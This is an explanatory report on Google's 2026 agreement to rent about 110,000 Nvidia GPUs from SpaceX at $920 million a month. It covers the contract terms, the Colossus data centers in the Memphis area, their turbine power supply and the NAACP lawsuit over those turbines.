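# Google's $920 million-a-month agreement to rent AI computing from SpaceX

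## The companies and the computing involved

On June 5, 2026, SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, disclosed that Google would pay it $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, the standard hardware for training and running AI models. The full fee applies from October 2026 through June 2029, for a total of about $30.4 billion over 33 months unless either company ends the agreement early. The chips are in data centers of xAI, a competitor of Google that develops the Grok models and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.

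SpaceX published the terms one week before its shares began trading, in a free writing prospectus, a supplement to the documents a company uses to offer shares to the public. Google and SpaceX signed their "Cloud Service Agreement" on the day of the filing, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes from it. The deal was SpaceX's second of this kind in about a month. In May it had agreed to rent computing to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to the Reuters report *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Babu, 2026).

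### SpaceX, xAI and Google

Musk started SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of settling Mars. The company now launches more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit worldwide each year and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. These figures come from the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which also divides the business into three segments. Their results for 2025, in billions of dollars, were as follows.

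| Segment | Main business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Rocket launches | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity | Starlink | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| AI | Grok, X and computing | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

SpaceX used the money Starlink earned to fund AI. The AI segment brought in about a sixth of the revenue but accounted for about three fifths of capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. At the full fee, the Google contract would bring in $11 billion over twelve months, more than three times the AI segment's 2025 revenue and close to Starlink's.

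SpaceX's 2025 figures for AI include results from xAI, which SpaceX did not own that year. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its past results under accounting rules that treat the businesses as if they had always been combined.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. On March 28, 2025, xAI took over X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought the enlarged xAI and paid in shares. According to the article *xAI Blasts Off*, the $1.25 trillion reported in headlines such as *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) was the combined value of the two companies, not the price of xAI.

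Musk's stated reason for the purchase was to put data centers in space. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he believed moving computing into orbit would help overcome the high cost of electricity and other resources on Earth. Two days after the purchase, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) gave a less flattering account, reporting that xAI's holding company carried billions of dollars of debt and had little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The two accounts are compatible. SpaceX expects to launch its first computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest, so the computing it could rent out in the spring of 2026 was on the ground, at the two Memphis-area sites that xAI had built and named Colossus and Colossus II.

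SpaceX also calls its AI business SpaceXAI, and it used that name when it announced the Anthropic agreement, as Teslarati's *SpaceXAI signs agreement with Anthropic for massive AI supercomputer access* shows. The AI segment in the company's accounts includes X's advertising and subscription income, so growth in the segment's revenue does not by itself show that more people are paying for Grok.

Google, which belongs to Alphabet, develops AI and sells cloud computing. Its Gemini models compete with Grok and Claude. Its cloud business rents computing to other companies and sells them services that run on it, including Gemini Enterprise, an AI subscription for large businesses. Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use xAI's data* pointed out that Google also has a global network of data centers and is building more, which makes it an unusual customer for rented computing.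 A Google Cloud spokesperson described the rental as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise. Google and SpaceX had already entered a cloud partnership in 2021, according to Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*.

### Chips, training and inference

In the AI industry, "compute" means the processing capacity needed to train and run models. SpaceX defines it more broadly in its prospectus, as the whole infrastructure, including processors, networking, storage and power systems. The broader definition is useful because a customer can't use a chip without the rest.

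The most expensive part is usually the GPU, or graphics processing unit. An ordinary processor (a CPU) is built to work through varied instructions quickly, while a GPU does many similar calculations in parallel. This suits AI models because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI developers use Nvidia's GPUs. Google designs its own chip for this type of calculation, the TPU, or tensor processing unit. It installs TPUs in its own data centers and offers them to cloud customers. The agreement with SpaceX is for Nvidia GPUs. Software tuned for one kind of chip generally needs some adaptation to run well on the other.

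Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, the computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer users is called inference. A single answer needs only a small part of a cluster, but the total work grows with the number of customers and questions. The work per question has also grown, because the "reasoning" models that developers introduced in 2024 give better answers when they have more computing time for each question. A surge in business customers, such as the one Google describes for Gemini Enterprise, mainly increases the need for inference, although a company could also train models on a rented cluster of this size.

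### What a rented cluster contains

Google ordered about as many chips as the first cluster at Colossus II has, though they are not necessarily the same chips. SpaceX reports that this cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, needs about 210 megawatts of power, and was running 91 days after work on it began.

The GPUs sit close together in racks, along with CPUs that prepare the data and distribute the work, and memory that holds the model and the data it is processing. The network connecting the racks matters almost as much as the chips in training, because thousands of GPUs work on one model and must continually exchange results, so a slow connection leaves all of them idle. SpaceX calls its clusters "coherent", meaning roughly that the machines can operate as a single computer.

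The 210 megawatts of electricity comes to an average of about 1.9 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, comparable to an electric heater running day and night. The first cluster at the older Colossus site, with about 100,000 of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips, needs about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Nearly all of this power becomes heat, which at these densities is hard to remove with air alone, so SpaceX uses liquid cooling. It started both sites almost entirely on its own generators, with large Tesla batteries to stabilize the supply, rather than waiting for a full connection to the public grid.

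Google's agreement covers GPUs, CPUs, memory and related components. SpaceX looks after the building, power and cooling, as is normal for the provider in a cloud contract.

Companies state the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) because power is often the limiting factor. Nameplate capacity is the maximum electrical power that the computing equipment is rated to draw. Fortune (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate capacity at the end of June 2026 and expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. If Google's chips draw about as much power as the first Colossus II cluster, they take up roughly 15% of the June capacity.

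Nameplate capacity leaves out the power used for cooling and other overheads. Engineers account for these with a separate ratio, power usage effectiveness, which is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. At an illustrative ratio of 1.2, a 210-megawatt cluster would need 252 megawatts in all. Nameplate capacity also doesn't measure how much useful work a data center does. Newer chips do more calculations per watt than older ones, so two data centers with the same nameplate capacity can be worth very different amounts to a tenant.

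### Reserved capacity and ordinary cloud computing

Most cloud customers pay for what they use. A company that uses 100 GPUs for ten hours pays for 1,000 GPU-hours. The provider rents its machines to many customers whose busy periods differ, and it bears the loss when machines sit idle. The customer has no guarantee that 100 GPUs will be available the next time it needs them.

A customer that reserves capacity pays a fixed fee for a set amount of hardware over a set period. Google therefore owes SpaceX $920 million a month however much it uses the chips. The customer takes on the risk that the machines sit idle, while the provider risks failing to have them ready on time. Some customers of SpaceX's programming interface for Grok pay for what they use, and others pay over the length of a contract to have access available when they need it.

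After 2026, either Google or SpaceX may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so it is in practice much less of a commitment than its 33 months at full price suggest. It still gives Google a very large block of chips in one place for its sole use, which pay-per-use rental could hardly supply.

Companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called "neoclouds". Unlike older cloud providers such as Google Cloud, they sell mostly GPU capacity. They exist because demand for AI computing has outrun supply and new data centers are slow to build. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt site built on empty land. A provider with chips already running can supply computing sooner than a customer could by building its own data center, and can charge extra for it, as Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit-rating agency Moody's, explained to Quiroz-Gutierrez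 (2026) in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*.

By August 2026, SpaceX itself was being called a neocloud, as in the heading "The rocket company that became a neocloud" in The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The label describes the new income well enough, but it fits the company less well. A neocloud has no large models of its own to train, whereas xAI does, and xAI cannot use chips for Grok while it is renting them to Google or Anthropic. xAI has also been a buyer of cloud computing, and the AI segment's costs for 2025 include substantial and rising payments for it.

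### Chronology

The contract dates come from Babu's report on SpaceX's filing. The date of the Anthropic signing comes from *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, and the listing date comes from Fortune (2026).

- **May 3, 2026:** Anthropic and SpaceX sign their agreement.
- **June 5, 2026:** SpaceX discloses the agreement with Google.
- **June 12, 2026:** SpaceX shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
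- **September 30, 2026:** Deadline for SpaceX to provide the agreed number of GPUs.
- **October 2026:** First month of the full fee.
- **After December 31, 2026:** Either company may give notice.

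## What the contract says

Outsiders know the contract mainly from SpaceX's description of it in the free writing prospectus of June 5, 2026. A signed agreement worth this much would normally be far longer than that description, which may simplify clauses on which a lot of money depends.

The terms are in a filing that SpaceX made on June 5 under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 433. Capefearadvisors gives its SEC accession number as 0001628280-26-041150. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) and Asianet Newsable (2026) instead attribute the disclosure to Amendment No. 2 to the registration statement, the main document for the share offering. SpaceX filed that amendment on June 3, but both outlets date the contract June 5, which would mean that SpaceX reported the signing two days before it happened.

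SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) for its offer to British retail investors, another Rule 433 filing from the same week, begins with a statement that SpaceX filed Amendment No. 2 on June 3. If the Google filing begins similarly, a hurried reader could mistake the amendment for the source of the news.

### The fee and the term

Google pays $920 million a month for access to "approximately 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs, memory, and other related components", according to the filing quoted by Tesla North. That is about $30 million a day, or roughly $8,400 a month for each GPU and its share of the other equipment.

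SpaceX gives one monthly figure for the whole term, so on the published terms Google would pay as much in June 2029 as in October 2026, for hardware nearly three years older. Newer chips will probably do the same work for less money by then, which makes the right to leave early worth more to Google than it would be if the price fell over time.

Google owes the full fee for 33 months, from October 2026 through June 2029. At $920 million a month, that comes to $30.36 billion. Some outlets count 32 months. Alpha Spread's *SpaceX Signs $920 Million-a-Month Cloud Deal With Google* (2026) gives that number, and Asianet Newsable's total of about $29.4 billion is 32 times the monthly fee. Subtracting October 2026 from June 2029 gives 32, but this leaves out one of the two end months, and Google owes the fee for both. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) uses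 a rounded figure that is close enough on either count.

### The ramp and the September 30 deadline

Before October, SpaceX was to bring the capacity into service in stages, "ramping up through September at a reduced fee". It has not published the reduced fee. Whatever Google paid in those months was in addition to the $30.36 billion. Even at the full rate, it would have owed less than $3.7 billion, because the contract was signed less than four months before the end of September.

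SpaceX had to give Google access to the agreed number of GPUs by September 30. If it missed that deadline, it had a one-month grace period. After that, according to Babu, Google could either terminate the agreement immediately or keep the GPUs SpaceX had provided and pay proportionately less.

If SpaceX had 88,000 GPUs ready at the end of October, which is 80% of the order, and Google kept them, Google's monthly fee would fall from $920 million to $736 million. SpaceX would lose $184 million a month, or $5.9 billion over the 32 months from November 2026 to June 2029. Each thousand missing GPUs would cost SpaceX about $8.4 million a month.

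If SpaceX falls short, only Google can choose between leaving and taking fewer chips. SpaceX could not hold Google to a smaller contract by delivering 88,000 GPUs and keeping the rest for Grok. As SpaceX describes the clause, any shortfall, however small, would let Google leave, though the contract itself may set a tolerance. Google would be unlikely to leave over a few hundred chips if it needed the computing. But if it had found cheaper computing by the autumn, even a small delay would have let it leave before the notice period that otherwise applies.

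In its description of the contract, SpaceX doesn't say what Google would owe after a shortfall for October, when the full fee is due but the grace period is still running. It also doesn't say whether the fee goes back up if SpaceX supplies the missing chips later.

SpaceX had 117 days from the signing to meet the deadline. If it had started a new cluster for Google on June 5 and taken 91 days to build it, as long as the first cluster at Colossus II took, it would have finished on September 4, less than four weeks before the deadline.

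SpaceX may have had a head start, with chips already installed or on order. The newsletter capefearadvisors doubts that the chips were already running. It argues that a seller with 110,000 idle GPUs would have charged the full rate at once, because waiting from July to October meant giving up about $2.76 billion. It also argues that the deadline clause was written for hardware not yet in place. The second argument is stronger, because a right to terminate for missing GPUs would have had little purpose if all of them were already installed. A slow start could also have suited Google, which needed time to move its software onto SpaceX's machines and had no reason to pay in full while it did so.

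### Notice, and the money that is committed

After December 31, 2026, either company may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The published terms require neither to give a reason, and SpaceX mentions no termination fee.

If Google or SpaceX gives notice on January 1, 2027, the agreement ends around April 1. Google would owe the full monthly fee of $920 million for October through March, a total of $5.52 billion, or 18% of the headline figure. It would owe the other $24.84 billion in full only if neither company ended the agreement early. The table gives the total for later notice dates, rounded to whole months and excluding the ramp fees.

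| Date of notice | End of agreement | Months at full fee | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | About April 1, 2027 | 6 | 5.52 |
| July 1, 2027 | End of September 2027 | 12 | 11.04 |
| January 1, 2028 | End of March 2028 | 18 | 16.56 |
| January 1, 2029 | About April 1, 2029 | 30 | 27.60 |
| No notice | June 30, 2029 | 33 | 30.36 |

From January 2027 on, SpaceX can at any time count on only about three more months of fees, or $2.7 billion. Google can count on the chips for the same period, so it cannot safely build a service that needs them for longer unless it can move the work elsewhere.

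The $5.5 billion was also conditional. The newsletter capefearadvisors, which reached the same figure the day after the filing, pointed out that Google owed nothing until SpaceX delivered. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the full-rate fees that Google cannot avoid once SpaceX delivers, because Google's ramp ended in September and the six months that follow have a stated price. The ramp payments add to it. The newsletter also argues that SpaceX left the committed months unpriced because they fall in the ramp. That fairly describes the contract with Anthropic but not Google's. Either side could end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice from the start, according to the prospectus passage that the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes.

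SpaceX's own accounts also suggest a sum well below the one in the headlines. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter of 2026 carry $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The Anthropic and Google contracts alone would bring in about $75 billion over their full terms. SpaceX evidently does not count most of that as contracted, as one would expect if it leaves out fees that customers can avoid by giving notice. The $14.1 billion covers several customers, so it can't confirm the estimate for Google.

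It is not publicly known which side asked for the notice clause, but both had a reason to want it. Google has called the rental "bridge capacity", which suggests a temporary arrangement that it would want to be able to end. SpaceX may want the chips back for Grok or for a customer that pays more. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment in the Anthropic contract, and that it might need the computing back if supply became very tight. The Google contract did not exist yet, but SpaceX had the same reason to ask for the notice clause a few days later.

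Google and SpaceX agreed to a longer initial commitment than SpaceX and Anthropic had. Late delivery is the only reason SpaceX has disclosed for which the agreement can be ended before the end of 2026. Half a year of assured fees is useful to SpaceX, which is about to spend heavily on a cluster, and Google knows it won't lose the computing capacity right after it starts using it.

### Ownership of models and data

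Google keeps ownership of its content, AI models and associated data, including all intellectual property rights in them. Such clauses are common in cloud contracts, but this one matters more because SpaceX develops a competing model, Grok. To run Gemini on SpaceX's chips, Google would have to load the model's parameters onto them, and those parameters are among Google's most valuable trade secrets. Under the clause, SpaceX doesn't gain the right to use the parameters for Grok merely because they are on its chips.

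Ownership alone does not keep anything secret, however. A cloud customer normally relies on encryption, limits on what the provider's staff can access, and a duty of confidentiality backed by penalties. SpaceX's description of the agreement mentions none of these. Google is very unlikely to have signed without some such protection, but outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

### What SpaceX has not disclosed

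Other details are missing that would help an outsider value the contract:

- SpaceX has not named the site. The chips could be at Colossus, at Colossus II or at both.
- It has not named the chip model. "NVIDIA GPUs" could mean anything from the H100s of the first Colossus cluster to the much faster GB300, and the same fee would be a bargain for one and expensive for the other.
- The reduced fee for the ramp is unknown, as is the schedule on which SpaceX was to hand over the chips before September 30.
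- SpaceX has published no service guarantees. A cloud provider usually promises that its machines will work for a certain share of the time and gives credits when they don't. With a fee of $30 million a day, the terms for an outage matter a great deal.
- It is not known whether Google may extend the contract, order more chips or give back part of the cluster while keeping the rest.

SpaceX could have told investors more about the Google contract. When it agreed later in June to rent computing to the AI developer Reflection, both the site and the chip became public. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for GB300s at Colossus II. That is about a sixth of Google's monthly payment.

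Publishing the contract would answer most of these questions. Under SEC rules, a company does not have to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless the business substantially depends on it. On May 29, a week before the Google signing, SEC staff cited that rule and asked SpaceX what thought it had given to filing the Anthropic agreement, according to capefearadvisors' report on the correspondence. The question applies nearly as well to Google's contract, because a year of the full fee equals well over half of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

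### Delivery and payment so far

No confirmation has emerged that SpaceX had all the GPUs ready by September 30. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the contract went ahead.

SpaceX was building fast enough. On its August 4 results call, SpaceX (2026) reported adding 0.4 gigawatts of nameplate capacity in the second quarter, nearly twice what the first Colossus II cluster needs. Anthropic and xAI also had a claim on the new capacity, so the total does not show how much was for Google.

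On the same call, Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said the Google and Anthropic deals would "start to ramp either later this quarter or in October", without saying which date applied to which customer. He may have meant that Google's capacity would start in October, in which case SpaceX was already planning to use the grace month, or only that the full fee would start then, as agreed in the contract. The remark was part of an answer about total revenue at the end of the year and is too vague to show that SpaceX expected to be late.

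SpaceX's third-quarter results came out on October 20, when the grace period would still have been running. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue was $7.6 billion, nearly three times the previous quarter's, and named the Google deal among the causes. If Google contributed to that revenue, it was already using some of the chips before October. The quarter ended on the day of the deadline, so any Google payments in it were at the reduced rate. The fourth-quarter results will be the first to include the full fee.

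Kowalski (2026) writes in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that by November 28 Google "already pays $920 million a month", the most direct statement available that the full fee has begun. But Kowalski cites SpaceX's filing for the amount, and the filing shows what Google agreed to pay, which could differ from what it is paying if chips were missing. Musk's claim that Google wants more computing also suggests that the full fee has begun, since a customer that had just ended the agreement over a late delivery would be unlikely to ask for more. However, Musk is the seller and has an interest in describing demand as strong.

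SpaceX would probably have had to announce a serious failure. A listed company must report the termination or material amendment of a major contract to the SEC, usually within four business days. capefearadvisors found no such report on the Google contract as of July 22, and none has come to light since. But the rule exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, and SpaceX could argue that renting out computing is now part of its ordinary business. The lack of an announcement is therefore better evidence against a termination, which would have been hard to hide, than against a modest cut in the number of chips.

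There is no report that either company has given notice. That tells us little about their intentions, because neither has the right to do so until after December 31, 2026.

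## The data centers and chips SpaceX is renting out

SpaceX rents out computing at two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus I and Colossus II. By mid-2026 they held roughly 670,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Google's order is about a sixth of that. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus I, so Google's chips are very probably at Colossus II. As of May 2026 that site was not connected to the public grid and ran on gas turbines, which are now the subject of a federal lawsuit. Its power supply is therefore one of the main risks to the Google contract.

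Much of what outsiders know about the sites comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers. It estimates their size from permits, company statements and satellite images, which show the cooling equipment. It can't see the chips inside a building, so its chip counts depend partly on what SpaceX and Musk have said.

### Colossus I

xAI built Colossus I inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the start of construction at April 24, 2024, and has about 100,000 H100s running by September 2, 131 days later. The company's own figure, in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, is 122 days, which is close enough. Colossus I then had more computing power than any other AI data center until June 2025, when the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle overtook it, according to Epoch AI.

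By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 next-generation chips in Nvidia's GB200 configuration. That brought the total to about 230,000 GPUs, which can draw about 340 megawatts with their storage and networking. Anthropic cited over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts when it announced its rental in May 2026.

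This mix of chips is a handicap for training one large model. The GPUs have to keep exchanging results, so usually none can start the next step until all have finished their share of the data. If every chip gets an equal share, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that one GB200 is worth about two and a half H100s. With equal shares, the 30,000 GB200s would work no faster than H100s, and the site would do the work of 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of about a sixth.

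Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but the two types also have different amounts of memory and handle different number formats. An H100 server usually links eight GPUs at the highest speed, while a GB200 rack links 72. A way of splitting up the model that suits one type may therefore use the other inefficiently, and engineers have to tune the software for both and keep them synchronized. The simplest solution is to leave the GB200s out of the run and use them for something else.

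The mix of GPUs in Colossus I may be part of the reason for the rentals, which Saleem's *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* presents as xAI abandoning a "messy GPU mix". But the mix never made large jobs impossible. xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February 2025, before the GB200s arrived. The mix also matters much less for inference, because each group of chips can serve its own users without waiting for the others, so Colossus I is worth more to a tenant with many users than to a developer that wants one very large training cluster.

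### Colossus II

Colossus II occupies several properties on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a company that tracks energy projects, lists a building of about a million square feet in Memphis and two properties in Southaven, Mississippi, a former warehouse and an old power plant site where the turbines stand.

The table compares the build times SpaceX reports with the dates by which Epoch AI believes each cluster was in place. The power figures cover only the GPU servers.

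| Cluster | GPUs | Server power, megawatts | Build time reported by SpaceX | In place by (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus I, first | 100,000 H100 | 130 | 122 days | September 2, 2024 |
| Colossus II, first | 110,000 GB200 | 210 | 91 days | October 19, 2025 |
| Colossus II, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 | 64 days | April 6, 2026 |
| Colossus II, third | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 | Not given | June 15, 2026 |

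The 91 days for the first Colossus II cluster can't cover all the work. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that crews were clearing land beside the building on February 28, 2025, and that the turbines were still not fully connected on September 8, more than six months later. SpaceX presumably starts its count when it begins fitting out the building, so the figure measures how fast it can fill a building it has already prepared. The second cluster took 64 days in a facility that already had much of the infrastructure in place, which is probably a better guide to what SpaceX could do for Google.

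The three clusters have about 440,000 GPUs in total. Cleanview puts the total at roughly 550,000, which is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's own numbers and may include chips that were still on order. SpaceX counts "processors", which is ambiguous because Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 modules each combine one CPU with two GPUs. But its power figures come to about two kilowatts per processor, which fits one GPU and its share of the server, whereas two GPUs would need nearly twice as much.

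Musk has announced capacity at Colossus II well before it existed. On January 17, 2026, he wrote that the site was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* cites satellite evidence of only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment that month. SpaceX's prospectus, published four months after Musk's post, gives a combined capacity of about one gigawatt for Colossus I and Colossus II. Epoch AI now expects Colossus II to reach 1.5 gigawatts around February 2027, ten months later than Musk said.

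### How fast the capacity is growing

The table compares, in gigawatts, the nameplate capacity SpaceX reported on its August results call with the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus I and Colossus II.

| Date | SpaceX | Epoch AI, both sites |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| End of March 2026 (Epoch AI: April 6) | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| End of June 2026 (Epoch AI: June 15) | 1.4 | 1.29 |
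| End of 2026 (Epoch AI: early 2027) | Over 2, planned | 1.87, projected |

SpaceX's figure is 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts higher every time. SpaceX may be counting computing equipment elsewhere or rating the same equipment more generously. Bavto (2026), writing for the data-center publication Baxtel, noted that the company never defined "nameplate compute" on the call. But the gap has narrowed as a share of the total, and both sources show that capacity more than tripled in a year.

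The latest independent figure for Colossus II's power capacity is about 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle's 1,037, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6. Epoch AI gave the same figure for mid-June. The site may not have grown since then, but the November ranking may also be repeating the older estimate, since Epoch AI's August page on the site relied on satellite images taken no later than June 23.

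To pass 2 gigawatts by the end of December, SpaceX would need to add at least 0.6 gigawatts in six months, about 1.5 times what it added in the second quarter. Epoch AI's projection suggests that Colossus I and Colossus II together will still be just short of 2 gigawatts in early 2027, when the third building at Colossus II is due.

SpaceX's plans for 2027 are far larger. Musk said in August that its total capacity at the end of that year would be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5. By October the company was confident of adding 10 gigawatts during 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Bavto notes that Memphis and Southaven could not hold the 15 gigawatts of power generation that Musk thinks realistic by then, so most of this growth would have to be at other sites. These plans have little bearing on whether Google got its chips in the autumn of 2026.

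### Who has which chips

SpaceX has never published a breakdown of its chips by customer. The estimate below compares the contracts with the GPUs in place by mid-June 2026 and excludes any added since.

| User | Colossus I | Colossus II | Disclosed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 230,000 | About 100,000 | All of Colossus I is disclosed; the number at Colossus II is inferred |
| Google | None | About 110,000 | The number is disclosed; the site is inferred |
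| Reflection | None | About 18,000 | The site and chip type are reported; the number is inferred |
| xAI, Cursor and others | None | About 210,000 | Inferred, as the remainder |
| Total | 230,000 | About 440,000 | Company statements and Epoch AI |

Anthropic's share is the hardest to determine. Its announcement covered only Colossus I, but in a prospectus passage quoted by Willison, SpaceX says Anthropic has access to computing "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". In *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, the newsletter writer measuredai puts Anthropic's total at roughly 325,000 GPUs. Subtracting Colossus I leaves about 100,000 at Colossus II, close to the size of one of its 110,000-chip clusters. The estimate is plausible but rough, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed it.

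The number of chips Google is renting is firm, but their location is uncertain. If Anthropic has every chip at Colossus I, Google's can be there only if Anthropic has given some up. SpaceX told investors in August that the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, which include Google's, are for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. So Google has most likely rented GB200s or GB300s at Colossus II. Epoch AI's August list of the site's users includes Anthropic, xAI and the coding tool Cursor but not Google, which makes sense if Google's rental had not yet started.

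Half of the third cluster would be enough for Google's order, and Epoch AI believes its power and cooling were ready by June 15, ten days after Google signed. This weakens but doesn't refute the newsletter capefearadvisors' argument that the hardware was not yet in place. Musk said in August that SpaceX aims to have far more power and cooling equipment than GPUs, because the GPUs cost so much more. A building can therefore look finished from above while many of its racks are still empty.

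The estimate for Reflection assumes that it pays the same price per GPU as Google, in which case its $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs. SpaceX says its terms have improved with each agreement, so Reflection may pay more per GPU and get fewer of them.

Much of the remainder may go to new customers. In July, SpaceX signed further cloud contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October. At Google's price, that would pay for about 130,000 GPUs, well over half of the remaining 210,000. SpaceX can meet some of this demand with new chips, since another 0.6 gigawatts would be enough for roughly 300,000. If that expansion is late, either a customer or xAI will have less computing than planned. Musk expects xAI to need about 10% of the company's computing to train Grok.

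### Power from turbines, batteries and the grid

The two sites get their electricity in very different ways. Colossus I received its first rented generators in June 2024. Aerial photographs at one point showed 35 gas turbines there, more than twice the 15 in its original permit plan. xAI removed many of them as the local utility connected the site to the grid. Cleanview estimates that Colossus I now has 300 megawatts from the grid and 198 megawatts from 12 remaining turbines, plus 119 Tesla Megapack batteries that can deliver about 120 megawatts. Its computing equipment needs about 340 megawatts, which leaves a reasonable margin even after accounting for cooling.

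Colossus II had no utility power when Cleanview examined it in May 2026. All its electricity came from the Southaven power plant site over the company's own lines. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines there in mid-May, with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. The turbines are both the main supply and the backup, whereas most data centers run on the grid and keep generators in reserve. Colossus II also has batteries, but they can cover only short interruptions.

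The site's only long-lasting backup is therefore whatever turbine capacity it isn't using. If cooling and other overheads add 20% to the 946 megawatts of computing equipment in place by mid-June, the site needs about 1,135 megawatts at full load. That leaves 165 megawatts of the May fleet in reserve, or about ten of the smaller turbines. Some turbines will always be out of service for maintenance, so the actual reserve was smaller. SpaceX had 69 temporary turbines by the end of July, which should have increased the reserve, although it was presumably running more chips by then.

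SpaceX must phase out all 69 of these turbines by July 2027 under an order it agreed with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, announced on July 31, Bavto reports. A permanent plant of 41 generators, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, is due to replace them. The department approved that plant in March, but SpaceX had installed none of the generators by mid-May.

The permanent plant would barely cover Colossus II at its June size. With the third building, the site would need about 1.8 gigawatts, on the same assumption about overheads. SpaceX can probably get the equipment, since it has ordered five much larger turbines, totaling 1.9 gigawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan and agreed in April to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines. It is less certain to get permission to run them in Southaven, given the disputes over the turbines already there.

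### The lawsuit over the turbines

The dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer needs an air permit. In July 2025 the Mississippi regulator told xAI that its turbines did not need one. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. On that basis, xAI installed them without permits.

In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private groups sue polluters. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint covers at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates they could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides each year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*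 gives an alleged total of over 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The larger figure probably covers more turbines. Both are allegations about what the turbines could emit, and the court has not ruled on them.

The US Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed, citing national and energy security. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has this power, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

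xAI lost its own attempt to end the case on October 30. Brown accepted that the regulator had told the company of its view, but said the court was not bound by it. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She also rejected xAI's argument that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional.

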